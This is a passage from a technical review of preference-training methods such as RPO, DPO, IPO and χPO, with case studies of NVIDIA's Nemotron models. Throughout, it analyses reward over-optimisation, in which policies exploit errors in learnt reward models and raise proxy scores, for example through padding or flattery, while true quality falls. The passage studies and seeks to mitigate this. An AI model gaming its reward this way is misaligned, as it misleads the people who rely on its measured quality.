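| 3 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 83.0 |

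In the offline columns, the policy wrote fresh responses at the start of each round, and the judge scored them. By the third round, offline RPO had caught up with online RPO on these prompts, although online RPO was still slightly ahead on AlpacaEval (93.8% to 92.2%). Generating new responses a few times seems to capture most of the benefit of online training, and does so more efficiently because the policy can write all the responses for a round in parallel. DPO gained 15 points over three rounds, about as much as offline RPO, so using score differences isn't necessary for this improvement.

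### When the policy has to learn from a learnt judge

Developers who rely on human labels can't query the true judge during training. Sun and colleagues simulated this constraint by training new reward models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on the preference dataset and repeating the online runs with them. They still used the Nemotron judge to grade the results.

| Training | 8B, test prompts | 70B, test prompts |
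|---|---|---|
| Online KL-type RPO, true judge | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 85.7 |
| Online KL-type RPO, learnt reward model | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 52.9 |
| Online RLOO, learnt reward model | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 52.6 |
| Offline DPO on the preference pairs | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 81.7 |

With a poor reward model, nearly all the benefit of online training disappeared, and KL-type RPO no longer outperformed RLOO. DPO, which learnt directly from the preference pairs, did far better than either.

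During training, the learnt reward model's score kept rising while the true judge's score fell. This is the over-optimisation curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured, here produced with a reward-aware loss. It appeared under favourable conditions, since the reward models learnt from 120,000 comparisons with no labelling errors and the responses came from the same model that the policy started from.

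The win rates in the table understate the problem because Sun and colleagues again used the true judge to select the best checkpoint. The 70B policy's 52.9% is therefore its win rate near its peak. A developer without the true judge would see only the rising score and might train well past that point.

The mathematics shows why matching targets didn't help. As Zhang's lemma makes explicit, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty holds for any score, right or wrong. Suppose the learnt score of a response equals its true score r plus an error e. With η = 1, the policy that matches every target is

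π₀ × exp((r + e)/β) / Z = (ideal policy for the true scores) × exp(e/β) / constant.

The error thus carries over into the policy, and the exponential magnifies it. If the reward model overrates one padded answer by half a point and β is 0.1, the policy's odds of producing that answer rather than a correctly scored one are 148 times what the true scores justify. The loss is zero at this policy, so training does not correct the error.

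A finite target can stop a policy from overshooting its reward model, but it doesn't protect against errors in the reward model itself. Switching the distance measure between the implicit rewards and the scores from KL to squared, or back, changes how the policy approaches the target but not the target itself.

DPO has no such protection either, and its reward is also learnt from the preference pairs. Its advantage in this experiment probably comes from the responses it trained on. The offline policy compared only stored responses that the true judge had labelled, while the online policy kept generating new ones and was rewarded when the learnt reward model overrated them. Generating new responses had made online training better when the judge was right.

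### Repairing the reward model

Sun and colleagues left the training of better reward models to future work. An overlapping NVIDIA team took this up in April 2025 in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025). They trained a separate policy to find responses that the reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. They then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, in which the rejected response was one of these and the chosen response was an ordinary, above-average one. After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses.

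The policy training used RLOO, so only the reward model changed. In a test with a gold judge, the policy's peak quality was only slightly higher than before, but quality stayed near that peak instead of declining. On real preference data, with other language models as judges, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. The procedure took about three times as much compute. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that test would barely have shown the improvement.

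*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports this with a different form of adversarial training. It used the resulting reward models to train Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies tended to stay closer to their reference models, and a language-model judge preferred their answers to those of policies trained with ordinary reward models.

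Bukharin and colleagues' search also worked on the Nemotron-4 340B reward model, the "truth" in Sun and colleagues' experiment. For about 79% of the pairs that human annotators checked, the reward model had scored the worse response higher. Sun and colleagues could ignore such errors because they wanted to know how well each method optimises a given judge. But this means that a policy that learns to exploit the judge also counts as improved. The 93.8% win rate after three online rounds shows that training optimised the policy very effectively for the Nemotron reward model, but people comparing the same responses might have seen a smaller improvement or an earlier peak.

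## Llama-Nemotron: reward-aware training in later released models

NVIDIA used online RPO in a released model within months of Sun and colleagues recommending it. The Llama-Nemotron family has three open models, Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion), which NVIDIA built from Meta's Llama 3 models. All three can write out long reasoning before answering, and a line in the system prompt turns this on or off. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes different preference training for each size.

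### Three sizes, three recipes

Super went through two rounds of online RPO. In each round, the model answered prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and training ran for 500 steps with a batch size of 64. If the batch size counts prompts, each round covered the dataset about three times. Super's Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1 over the two rounds.

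NVIDIA says scores also improved on all its other benchmarks except IFEval. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted mathematics, coding or science, so NVIDIA speculates that the training helped the model use knowledge it already had. The improvements are hard to check because NVIDIA published no scores on these benchmarks from just before and after RPO. Its table compares the fine-tuned model with the finished one, which also went through a separate reinforcement-learning run and a merging step. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the fine-tuned model scored 50% and the finished one 60%, but RPO may account for only part of that gain.

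Nano gives a cleaner comparison, since RPO was its only training after fine-tuning. The model went through two offline rounds of RPO on its own responses. The first round mixed answers with and without reasoning, to make the on-off switch more reliable, and the second targeted instruction following. IFEval rose from 69.9% to 79.3% with reasoning on and to 82.1% with it off. Most scores with reasoning on changed little. The largest fall, from 51.6% to 47.1% on half of AIME25 (15 problems), is less than one problem. NVIDIA didn't report a DPO run on the same pairs, so the gain may come from the data.

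For Ultra, NVIDIA used GRPO, with eight responses per prompt and only 30 steps. Ultra's final Arena-Hard score was 87.0, close to Super's 88.3, so a high score evidently didn't require RPO. The two models differ too much to rank the methods by these scores. NVIDIA doesn't explain why it chose GRPO here, but it had already used GRPO to train Ultra's scientific reasoning.

### A target that 500 steps can't reach

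NVIDIA published the settings for Super (η = 3 and β = 0.00001) but didn't discuss what they imply, so the conclusions below are inferences from the published loss.

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1 point above another. The target gap is then 3. Dividing it by β gives the log-ratio gap needed to reach it, meaning the difference between the two responses' values of log(π/π₀):

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000.

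The odds of the better response over the worse one would have to rise by a factor with about 130,000 digits. Nearly all of the change would have to come from making the worse response less likely, because the better one's probability can't exceed 1. If the reference model gives the better response a log-probability of −500, raising it can contribute at most 500 to the required log-ratio gap of 300,000. Even a score difference of 0.01 requires a gap of 3,000.

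| Training run | η | β | Log-ratio gap for a score difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, offline | 1 | 0.001 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Sun and colleagues' 70B model, online | 10 to 30 | 0.003 to 0.01 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Llama-Nemotron Super, online | 3 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |

Super's reward model differs from the one used in the other two rows, so a point on its scale may not equal a point on theirs. But Super's target is 300 times as far away as the most distant target in the range NVIDIA searched for Nemotron-4.

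The effect on training is easiest to see with two responses and the KL-type loss that Sun and colleagues recommended, though *Llama-Nemotron* doesn't name the distance it uses. With a target of 3, the push on the gap starts at σ(3) − σ(0) = 0.453. If training then raises the log-ratio gap to 1,000, the implicit gap is still only 0.01, and the push is 0.450. With β = 0.01, a value within Nemotron-4's range, the same policy would have an implicit gap of 10, well past the target, and the loss would act to reduce the gap.

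In Super's training, the starting push for a score difference of 0.1 was 0.074, about a sixth of the push for a difference of 1. Near-ties therefore still got a weaker push, but the loss had practically no ceiling.

A small β also shrinks the gradient, but this does little to protect the policy by slowing training if the optimiser is Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so mostly cancels a constant factor. Sun and colleagues used Adam. If NVIDIA did too, the learning rate and the number of steps limited how far the policy could move. At Super's learning rate of 0.0000004, 500 steps can move each weight by roughly 0.0002 at most.

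Starting a second round with a new reference model changes the loss very little, because the implicit gap was still close to zero at the end of the first. Sun and colleagues give a different reason for working in rounds. They say rounds give developers more control over the quality of each new reference model than one long run with a small β would, and so make reward hacking less likely. This protection depends on what the developers measure. NVIDIA chose its Llama-Nemotron checkpoints by their scores on some of the reasoning benchmarks, which could reveal damage to reasoning but would probably miss an increase in flattery.

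Nano may have been able to reach its target log-ratio gap. Its β was 0.03. NVIDIA didn't publish η, but if it was 1, a score difference of 1 would give a target gap of 33, which is an average change of about 0.07 per token over a 500-token response.

### Instruction following against chat quality

Fine-tuning on reasoning examples had made Super worse at following precise instructions. It scored 81.9% on IFEval, compared with 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model NVIDIA had built it from. NVIDIA therefore trained Super with RLOO for fewer than 120 steps before RPO. The reward came from a program that checked whether each response met its instructions.

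The two kinds of training worked against each other. Optimising for IFEval could lower the Arena-Hard score, and optimising for chat could lower IFEval. NVIDIA's answer was to merge models, which means averaging the weights of two checkpoints:

merged weights = (1 − α) × first checkpoint + α × second checkpoint.

Changing α gives a range of models between the two. NVIDIA chose a model from the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one benchmark without losing on the other. The finished Super scored 89.2% on IFEval and 88.3 on Arena-Hard. Merging gave mixed results elsewhere, so NVIDIA didn't use it for Nano or Ultra. NVIDIA used merging again in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) to balance reasoning against chat. It tried nine values of α and found that about 0.5 worked well.

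IFEval and Arena-Hard measure different abilities, and a model can get worse at one while truly improving at the other. The fall in IFEval during RPO therefore does not by itself show that the policy over-optimised the reward model's score. The conflict also occurred in the other direction. Training against the instruction checker could hurt chat quality even if the checker made no mistakes, because it does not measure whether an answer is helpful or pleasant.

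NVIDIA's later work supports this reading. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a single type of task, including mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, often caused lasting drops in scores on other benchmarks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on many types of task at once, which avoids the problem at an earlier stage than merging does.

Over-optimisation may still have played a part. If the reward model gave high scores to full, friendly answers that ignored an instruction users cared about, then its errors caused the fall in IFEval. NVIDIA published Arena-Hard scores only from before the first round and after the second, so the scores can't show whether chat quality peaked while the reward kept rising.

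### From RPO to GRPO

NVIDIA seems to have stopped using RPO in its main models after Llama-Nemotron. In later descriptions of its preference training, the company names GRPO or DPO and gives no reason for dropping RPO.

The change was already visible in Nemotron Nano 2 (August 2025). NVIDIA used GRPO with a Qwen-based reward model to improve chat quality, and repeated rounds of DPO to improve tool use. Nemotron 3 Nano, released that December, used GRPO for both chat and checkable tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) kept GRPO but let the model generate new responses while earlier ones were still being used for training.

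The switch from online RPO to GRPO may matter less than one would expect from the names. With a target as distant as Super's, RPO pushes each response by approximately its softmax share of the scores minus an equal share. GRPO instead uses the response's score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation. If the reward is simply pass or fail, both methods push responses in the same proportions within a group. For example, when one response out of four passes, both push it up three times as hard as they push each failing response down. The methods still differ in how much weight they give each group, and their proportions within a group differ when scores are graded.

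For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA switched to a generative reward model, which reads two responses, reasons about them in text and then scores them. It justified the change by citing earlier studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry reward models, reducing the risk of reward hacking. NVIDIA also reported that its model's accuracy on reward-model benchmarks rose during training. This is limited support, because Baldo and colleagues found that a retrained reward model with much the same test accuracy had different weaknesses.

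The generative reward model itself learnt from a distance penalty. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, its training reward was

−|error in first score| − |error in second score| − |error in ranking|.

If the labels are scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, predicting scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1 earns −2. NVIDIA was still penalising distance from a target in both directions, but to make the judge accurate rather than to restrain the policy.

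The policy was then trained to maximise the judge's scores, with some adjustments. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compared each response with the next, and the last with the first. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. When two responses had equal scores, the ranking broke the tie. For example, two responses that both scored 4, with a ranking of 2, became 5.5 and 2.5. This gap of 3 is wider than the gap between responses scored 4 and 3, so the tie-break can exaggerate small differences in quality, which RPO was designed to avoid.

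Responses also got longer quickly during this training. NVIDIA distinguishes this from reward hacking because most of the added length was in the reasoning, which was not part of the judge's input. To shorten responses, NVIDIA added a bonus for those shorter than others to the same prompt, and another for the shortest response if its quality score was near the top of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

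### Where offline preference training survived

NVIDIA continued to use DPO in some of its work. An appendix to *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes an experiment on a model that sometimes tried to call tools it didn't have. Fifty steps of DPO cut the rate of such calls from 8.3% to 0.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 69.2%. NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had done about as well. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on a model that also handles images and video, describes a DPO stage combined with a second loss that classifies each response as good or bad.

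In all these cases, most pairs consist of a correct answer and a wrong one, or a working tool call and a broken one. Few of these pairs are near-ties, where RPO differs most from DPO. A pass-or-fail label also doesn't indicate how much worse the losing response is, so a reward-aware target would add little.

For its larger models, NVIDIA turned to another kind of distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as the number of task types grew, each had too few examples per batch. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist teachers. After a round of GRPO, the main model wrote its own responses and learnt from the teachers' detailed feedback on them. The targets come from other language models and the responses are always new, unlike in Fisch and colleagues' method.

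*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes two of the most recent models. Super combines reinforcement learning from checkable rewards and human feedback with distillation from several teachers, including one for alignment. The smaller Lightning has no human-feedback stage. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes a model for local use that NVIDIA trained first with the generative reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra, then with GRPO on tool use and software tasks.

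## Over-optimisation curves: limits on the gap against coverage of the data

NVIDIA mostly published the scores of finished models, which don't show whether quality peaked earlier in training. In 2024, Rafailov, the lead author of the DPO paper, and other colleagues tested whether it did for DPO and two related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. None of the three methods uses a separate reward model, yet quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference model.

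Later work offers two explanations for over-optimisation. One is that the implicit gap between chosen and rejected responses grows too wide, in which case limiting the gap should help. The other is that training moves probability to responses the data don't cover, and no limit on the gap in the stored pairs can make those responses good.

### Curves for DPO, SLiC and IPO

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries. They used seven values of β for each loss, which produced policies at many distances from the reference model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset, at the end of training and at four earlier checkpoints.

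The three losses behave differently once the implicit gap a exceeds 1. SLiC, a 2023 method, uses a hinge loss.

| Method | Loss | Effect on a gap above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(a) | keeps widening it, with less and less force |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − a) | none |
| IPO | (a − 1)² | narrows it |

The original IPO loss targets a gap of one half, but the two targets differ only in units, since doubling β turns one into the other.

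Rafailov and colleagues found that, with all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a low β, which lets the policy move far from the reference model, did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model started to over-optimise almost immediately with every method. DPO and SLiC showed the same rise and fall with a Gemma model on Anthropic's preference data.

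IPO was the most resistant to over-optimisation. It moved less far from the reference model at the same β, and its 6.9-billion-parameter policies showed little or no decline. A constant target gap therefore helped, but it didn't protect the smallest model. SLiC stops widening the gap at 1 but still over-optimised about as much as DPO, possibly because many pairs never reach that limit. With β = 0.01, a gap of 1 requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

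The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula, so the hump is much better established than the exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried penalising length, a common target of over-optimisation. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

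### A cutoff for every pair

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, tested a cutoff more directly. Let M be the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The RePO loss is

max(0, γ − M).

The loss pushes equally hard on every pair whose gap is below the threshold γ and stops pushing once the gap exceeds it. The loss uses no reference model. With a threshold of 0.4, training on a pair stops when the tokens of the chosen response are typically about 1.5 times as probable as those of the rejected one.

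Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B with thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. As the threshold rose, the average gap over the training pairs kept growing, but win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard rose and then fell. With a threshold of 0, training stops using a pair as soon as the chosen response is more probable per token, so the policy learns too little, while with a threshold of 1 most pairs keep updating the policy throughout training. In a 467-step run with a threshold of 0.4, the share of pairs whose gap exceeded the threshold rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400.

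The hump supports the idea that very wide gaps are harmful. A cap that is too low also lowers quality, so the cap has to be tuned, like β or the number of training steps. Wu and colleagues plotted win rate against the average gap instead of KL divergence, so their curves can't show whether RePO produces better quality than DPO at the same KL divergence. Each run made only one pass over the data, so we also don't know whether a well-chosen cap would keep quality steady in a longer run.

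The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after Wu and colleagues tuned each method. The second Llama column uses pairs ranked by a stronger reward model. SimPO averages over tokens like RePO, but keeps widening the gap.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, better pairs | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 26.9 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 65.1 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
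| DPO | 40.2 | 48.2 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| RePO | 46.7 | 57.7 | 30.4 | 73.6 |

IPO did worse than DPO in three of the four settings, as in Kim and colleagues' comparison. IPO resists over-optimisation but seems to peak lower, so a developer who can stop training at the right moment may prefer DPO. RePO beat SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points, which suggests a small benefit from the cutoff. SLiC also has a cutoff but did far worse than RePO, so other details of the loss matter more.

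Wu and colleagues also added the cutoff to DPO while keeping DPO's stronger updates for pairs with narrower gaps. The win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.8% on the better Llama pairs and from 70.4% to 71.8% on Gemma. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.2 during training also helped, which fits their view that a policy needs strong updates early and is more likely to overfit later.

RePO's threshold is the same for every pair, so these experiments provide evidence about caps in general but very little about caps that depend on a reward model's scores.

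### Holding up the likelihood of the pair

A cap on the gap still allows both responses to become less likely together. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise this directly. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the typical per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy (each response's total probability raised to the power of one over its length), and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the same quantities under the reference model. Their method, N-DPO, adds this penalty to a length-normalised DPO loss:

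λ × (log[(p⁺ + p⁻) / (q⁺ + q⁻)])².

This is a distance penalty on the pair's total likelihood. The policy can still move probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, but the penalty applies if the total rises or falls.

The penalty is small even when the chosen response becomes much less likely. Suppose the per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both start at 0.5, then fall to 0.45 and 0.40 respectively. If the responses are 300 tokens long, the chosen one has become about 50 trillion times less likely. With λ = 0.025, the value used for Llama, the penalty is only 0.0007, while the DPO loss is about 0.53. But the DPO loss is the same whether both log-probabilities rise or fall by the same amount, so even a weak penalty can influence which of the two happens.

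Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last method is DPO with an added supervised loss on the chosen response.

| Model | Win rate: before | DPO | N-DPO | DPO + supervised loss | Tests: DPO | N-DPO | DPO + supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
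| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 20.1 | −2.8 | −1.0 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 4.1 | −3.3 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| OLMo-7B | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.7 | −1.6 | +0.7 | −4.9 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures with all three models. However, it also normalises for length, and the chosen N-DPO runs used about three times DPO's learning rate. When Im and colleagues removed only the penalty, the win rate fell by 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. N-DPO's own score on Llama varied by more than this within the paper, from 25.0% in the main comparison to 29.4% in this test. The same penalty didn't reliably help SimPO either, raising OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but slightly lowering the other two.

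The analysis of individual tokens is more informative. In the Llama run with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But the token whose log-probability fell most in each response typically lost about 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. In the tables for the other two models, tokens that fell by more than 2 made up 4.9% of the total for Mistral and 1.8% for OLMo. By a rough calculation, they account for about two-thirds of the net fall in log-probability in both cases. Full stops, line breaks and common words such as "the" were among the most frequent of these tokens.

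This helps to explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making good answers much less likely. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens can make the whole response improbable even if the policy has hardly changed elsewhere. For example, if the policy becomes more likely to continue a sentence where the stored response ended it, it may still produce much the same content.

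Im and colleagues say the penalty reduces these extreme changes. It did so on Llama, and the worst fall on OLMo shrank from 57 to 28. But on Mistral the worst fall grew from 23 to 40, and the average outlier also got worse. The higher learning rate may explain the Mistral results, but the tables don't show that the penalty reduces extreme changes in general.

### A likely response is not always a better one

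An earlier study, *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024), casts doubt on the aim of keeping the chosen response as likely as possible. The researchers trained Cohere's Command R models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each. They then used a strong reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other leading models.

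The best policies were usually in the middle of the range for both the likelihood of chosen responses and the width of the gap, and weren't at the top for either. On UltraFeedback, very wide gaps coincided with falling quality, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the data. So IPO's finite target didn't prevent a decline here, although it nearly had in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The target may have been out of reach in some runs, because IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β, and this is very large when τ is small.

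Policies that made the chosen responses less likely wrote more varied answers, which Shi and colleagues think helped them with new prompts up to a point. Policies that kept the chosen responses likely did better on two tests of factual recall. Adding a supervised loss to DPO changed quality only when the loss was strong enough to change the likelihood of the chosen responses, and making them too likely could also be harmful. This fits Im and colleagues' experiment, in which the supervised loss did poorly on Llama and OLMo. Rafailov and colleagues had also found that the win rate first rose and then fell as the chosen responses became less likely.

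N-DPO doesn't contradict these results, because it holds the pair's total steady without always raising the likelihood of the chosen response. But if a few tokens account for most of the fall in likelihood, the average likelihood is a crude measure of how much a policy has changed.

Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that developers could use to decide when to stop training, without needing a judge. Both use the policy's ten most probable next tokens. In DPO and IPO runs, the entropy of these ten (how evenly the policy spreads probability among them) rose at first, and its later fall often coincided with the fall in quality. In hinge-loss runs, the entropy kept rising but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, so the policy more often picked an unlikely word and could switch language mid-answer. Neither sign shows where the lost probability goes.

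### What the stored pairs leave open

The coverage explanation starts from the fact that a distilled policy can exactly match the score difference between two stored responses while mostly generating a third response that is never compared with them in the data. DPO, SLiC and IPO have the same weakness, because their losses also depend only on the ratio of the two stored responses' probabilities.

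Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step of a short path. They first trained it to imitate three paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. With β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, all three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data. The result varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, which is expected if many policies fit the data equally well.

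IPO's failure here is the clearest evidence against relying on a target gap, because IPO drifted to unseen paths even though its target was finite. The language-model results also count against it, since accuracy at ranking the stored pairs had no visible relationship with win rate among policies of the same size. A score-based target would share this weakness. Fisch and colleagues proved that matching the scores gives the right policy, but their proof requires data that cover every response.

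### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, blame the KL penalty. (This is a different Huang from those behind R2M and DCRM.) They argue that it is too weak to keep a policy within the region that the data cover, and replace it with a stronger one based on the χ²-divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average of (z − 1)² over responses from the reference model, where z = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x).

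Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in a million samples, and the reward model overrates it by 100 points but scores everything else correctly. On the reference model's own text, the error has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so nobody is likely to notice it. Now suppose the policy writes this response 10% of the time, taking the probability evenly from the others.

| Quantity | Value |
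|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | 1.06 |
| χ²-divergence | about 10,000 |
| Increase in the average overrating | 10 points |

The KL divergence is a modest 1.06, yet the policy's average score is now 10 points too high. The χ²-divergence is large because it squares the ratio z. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most the error's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the χ²-divergence. Here that is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the actual increase. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound from the standard deviation alone.

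Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. In DPO the implicit reward is β log z. Adding half the χ²-divergence to the KL penalty and solving for the best policy, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

implicit reward = β (z + log z),

again up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The new z makes it expensive to raise a response's probability far above its reference level. If the reward model overrates a response by half a point and β is 0.1, DPO's formula makes it 148 times more likely relative to the others than it should be. With χPO's formula the factor is about 4.5, assuming that the correct score would have left the response's probability unchanged and ignoring the small shift in the normalising term.

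The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy of interest. With a suitable β, and apart from factors for the range of rewards and the size of the model class, the shortfall is at most of the order of

√(C / N).

N is the number of pairs, and C is the average of z over the responses the comparison policy writes. If the comparison policy writes each of its responses about ten times as often as the reference model does, C is about 10. Theorists call C single-policy concentrability because the data need to cover only one good policy. The bounds of Viano and colleagues instead require the data to cover every policy that the model might become.

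If the best policy writes responses that the reference model almost never writes, C is very large, and χPO is guaranteed only to perform nearly as well as policies that the data cover. The best β also depends on C, which developers don't know.

χPO does not limit the gap either, because log z still goes to minus infinity as a rejected response's probability approaches zero. If both stored responses have become much less likely than under the reference model, z is close to zero for each, and the χPO loss on that pair is almost the same as DPO's. The protection therefore applies when a response becomes much more likely, which may not be visible in a stored pair.

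### Weighting pairs by what the policy still writes

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tested χPO against a method of their own. They start by approximating the DPO loss near the beginning of training. Let ρ be the log-ratio gap, which is the implicit gap divided by β. For small gaps,

−log σ(βρ) ≈ 0.693 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

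The middle term widens the gap and the last term restrains it. When the policy generates its own training responses, the gradient of the last term matches that of a KL penalty on average, up to a constant, but this doesn't hold for stored responses. If both stored responses in a pair become a thousand times less likely, ρ stays at zero, so the last term applies no restraint.

Their remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

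w = [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] × [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)],

with a cap so that a few pairs can't dominate. (The printed formula takes the larger of this product and the cap, but a cap requires the smaller.) If the reference model wrote the stored responses, the uncapped weights make the average loss equal to what it would be on pairs the policy wrote itself. When both responses have fallen to a tenth of their original probability, the pair's weight is 0.01.

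The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of TL;DR summaries. Llama-3.2-3B policies then learnt from these pairs for two passes, with β at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 and three training runs per setting. The gold judge compared the policies' summaries with the chosen summaries.

At β = 0.01, DPO and its versions with a supervised loss or a length penalty over-optimised, peaking after 30% to 40% of the data and then declining. χPO and the importance-sampling method avoided this. The importance-sampling policy kept improving or held steady, with much less KL divergence, and had the highest average win rate at each β. With its best cap, about 2.7, it won around 92% of comparisons.

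This is one of the few experiments to follow DPO-type remedies past the usual peak with a known judge, and the repeated runs make it more convincing. The evidence from ordinary benchmarks, for which the researchers fixed β at 0.05 and trained for one pass, is less clear.

| Method | Anthropic data, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.39 |
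| DPO + supervised loss | 66.5 | 5.8 | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.09 |
| Importance sampling | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.44 |

A one-point difference on AlpacaEval is only about eight questions. χPO scored below DPO on the other two tests, perhaps because the two methods work best at different values of β.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the average probability ratio fell during training, so more and more pairs stopped contributing. At low β, training effectively stopped at a KL divergence of about 30. The method therefore resembles RePO, except that a pair drops out when its responses become unlikely under the policy instead of when its gap is wide. Dropping these pairs stops the policy from training on responses it is now unlikely to generate, but provides no information about the responses that have replaced them.

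### Staying where the reward model has data

In reinforcement learning, the reward model may score the policy's new responses wrongly. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues also train the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data, so that it can recognise similar text. If the policy picks a token that the prediction rules out, their method, BSPO, assigns that choice the lowest possible value. Choices within the data keep their ordinary value, so BSPO doesn't penalise distance as such.

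Their gold judge was a Llama-3-8B reward model, which labelled 30,000 pairs to train proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The starting policy was Alpaca-7B. To check the premise, they first compared responses from the policy with responses from its starting model. The proxy agreed with the gold judge 75.9% of the time when the policy's response contained only supported tokens, about as often as on ordinary test pairs. Agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance, when the response contained unsupported tokens.

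With ordinary reinforcement learning, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as the gold score began to fall. BSPO kept this number low, and its gold score kept rising with all three proxies. Most of the alternatives over-optimised, including two that combined four reward models.

Dai and colleagues tried several KL penalty strengths. The gold score rose consistently only when the penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, and fell at larger distances. BSPO's gold score kept rising at KL distances where the penalised policies had already got worse. The same KL distance can therefore be safe or harmful, depending on whether the reward model can still score the policy's text reliably.

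They also ran the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues, which holds the reward near a threshold. The proxy score stayed close to its target, but the gold score kept changing. RCfD could have the same problem, since it also targets a score.

A practical version of BSPO needs a cutoff for what counts as unsupported, because a language model gives every token some probability above zero. BSPO also does not correct errors within the data, and even on supported responses the proxy disagreed with the gold judge about a quarter of the time. A new kind of prompt may also have no well-covered answers.

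### How far each explanation goes

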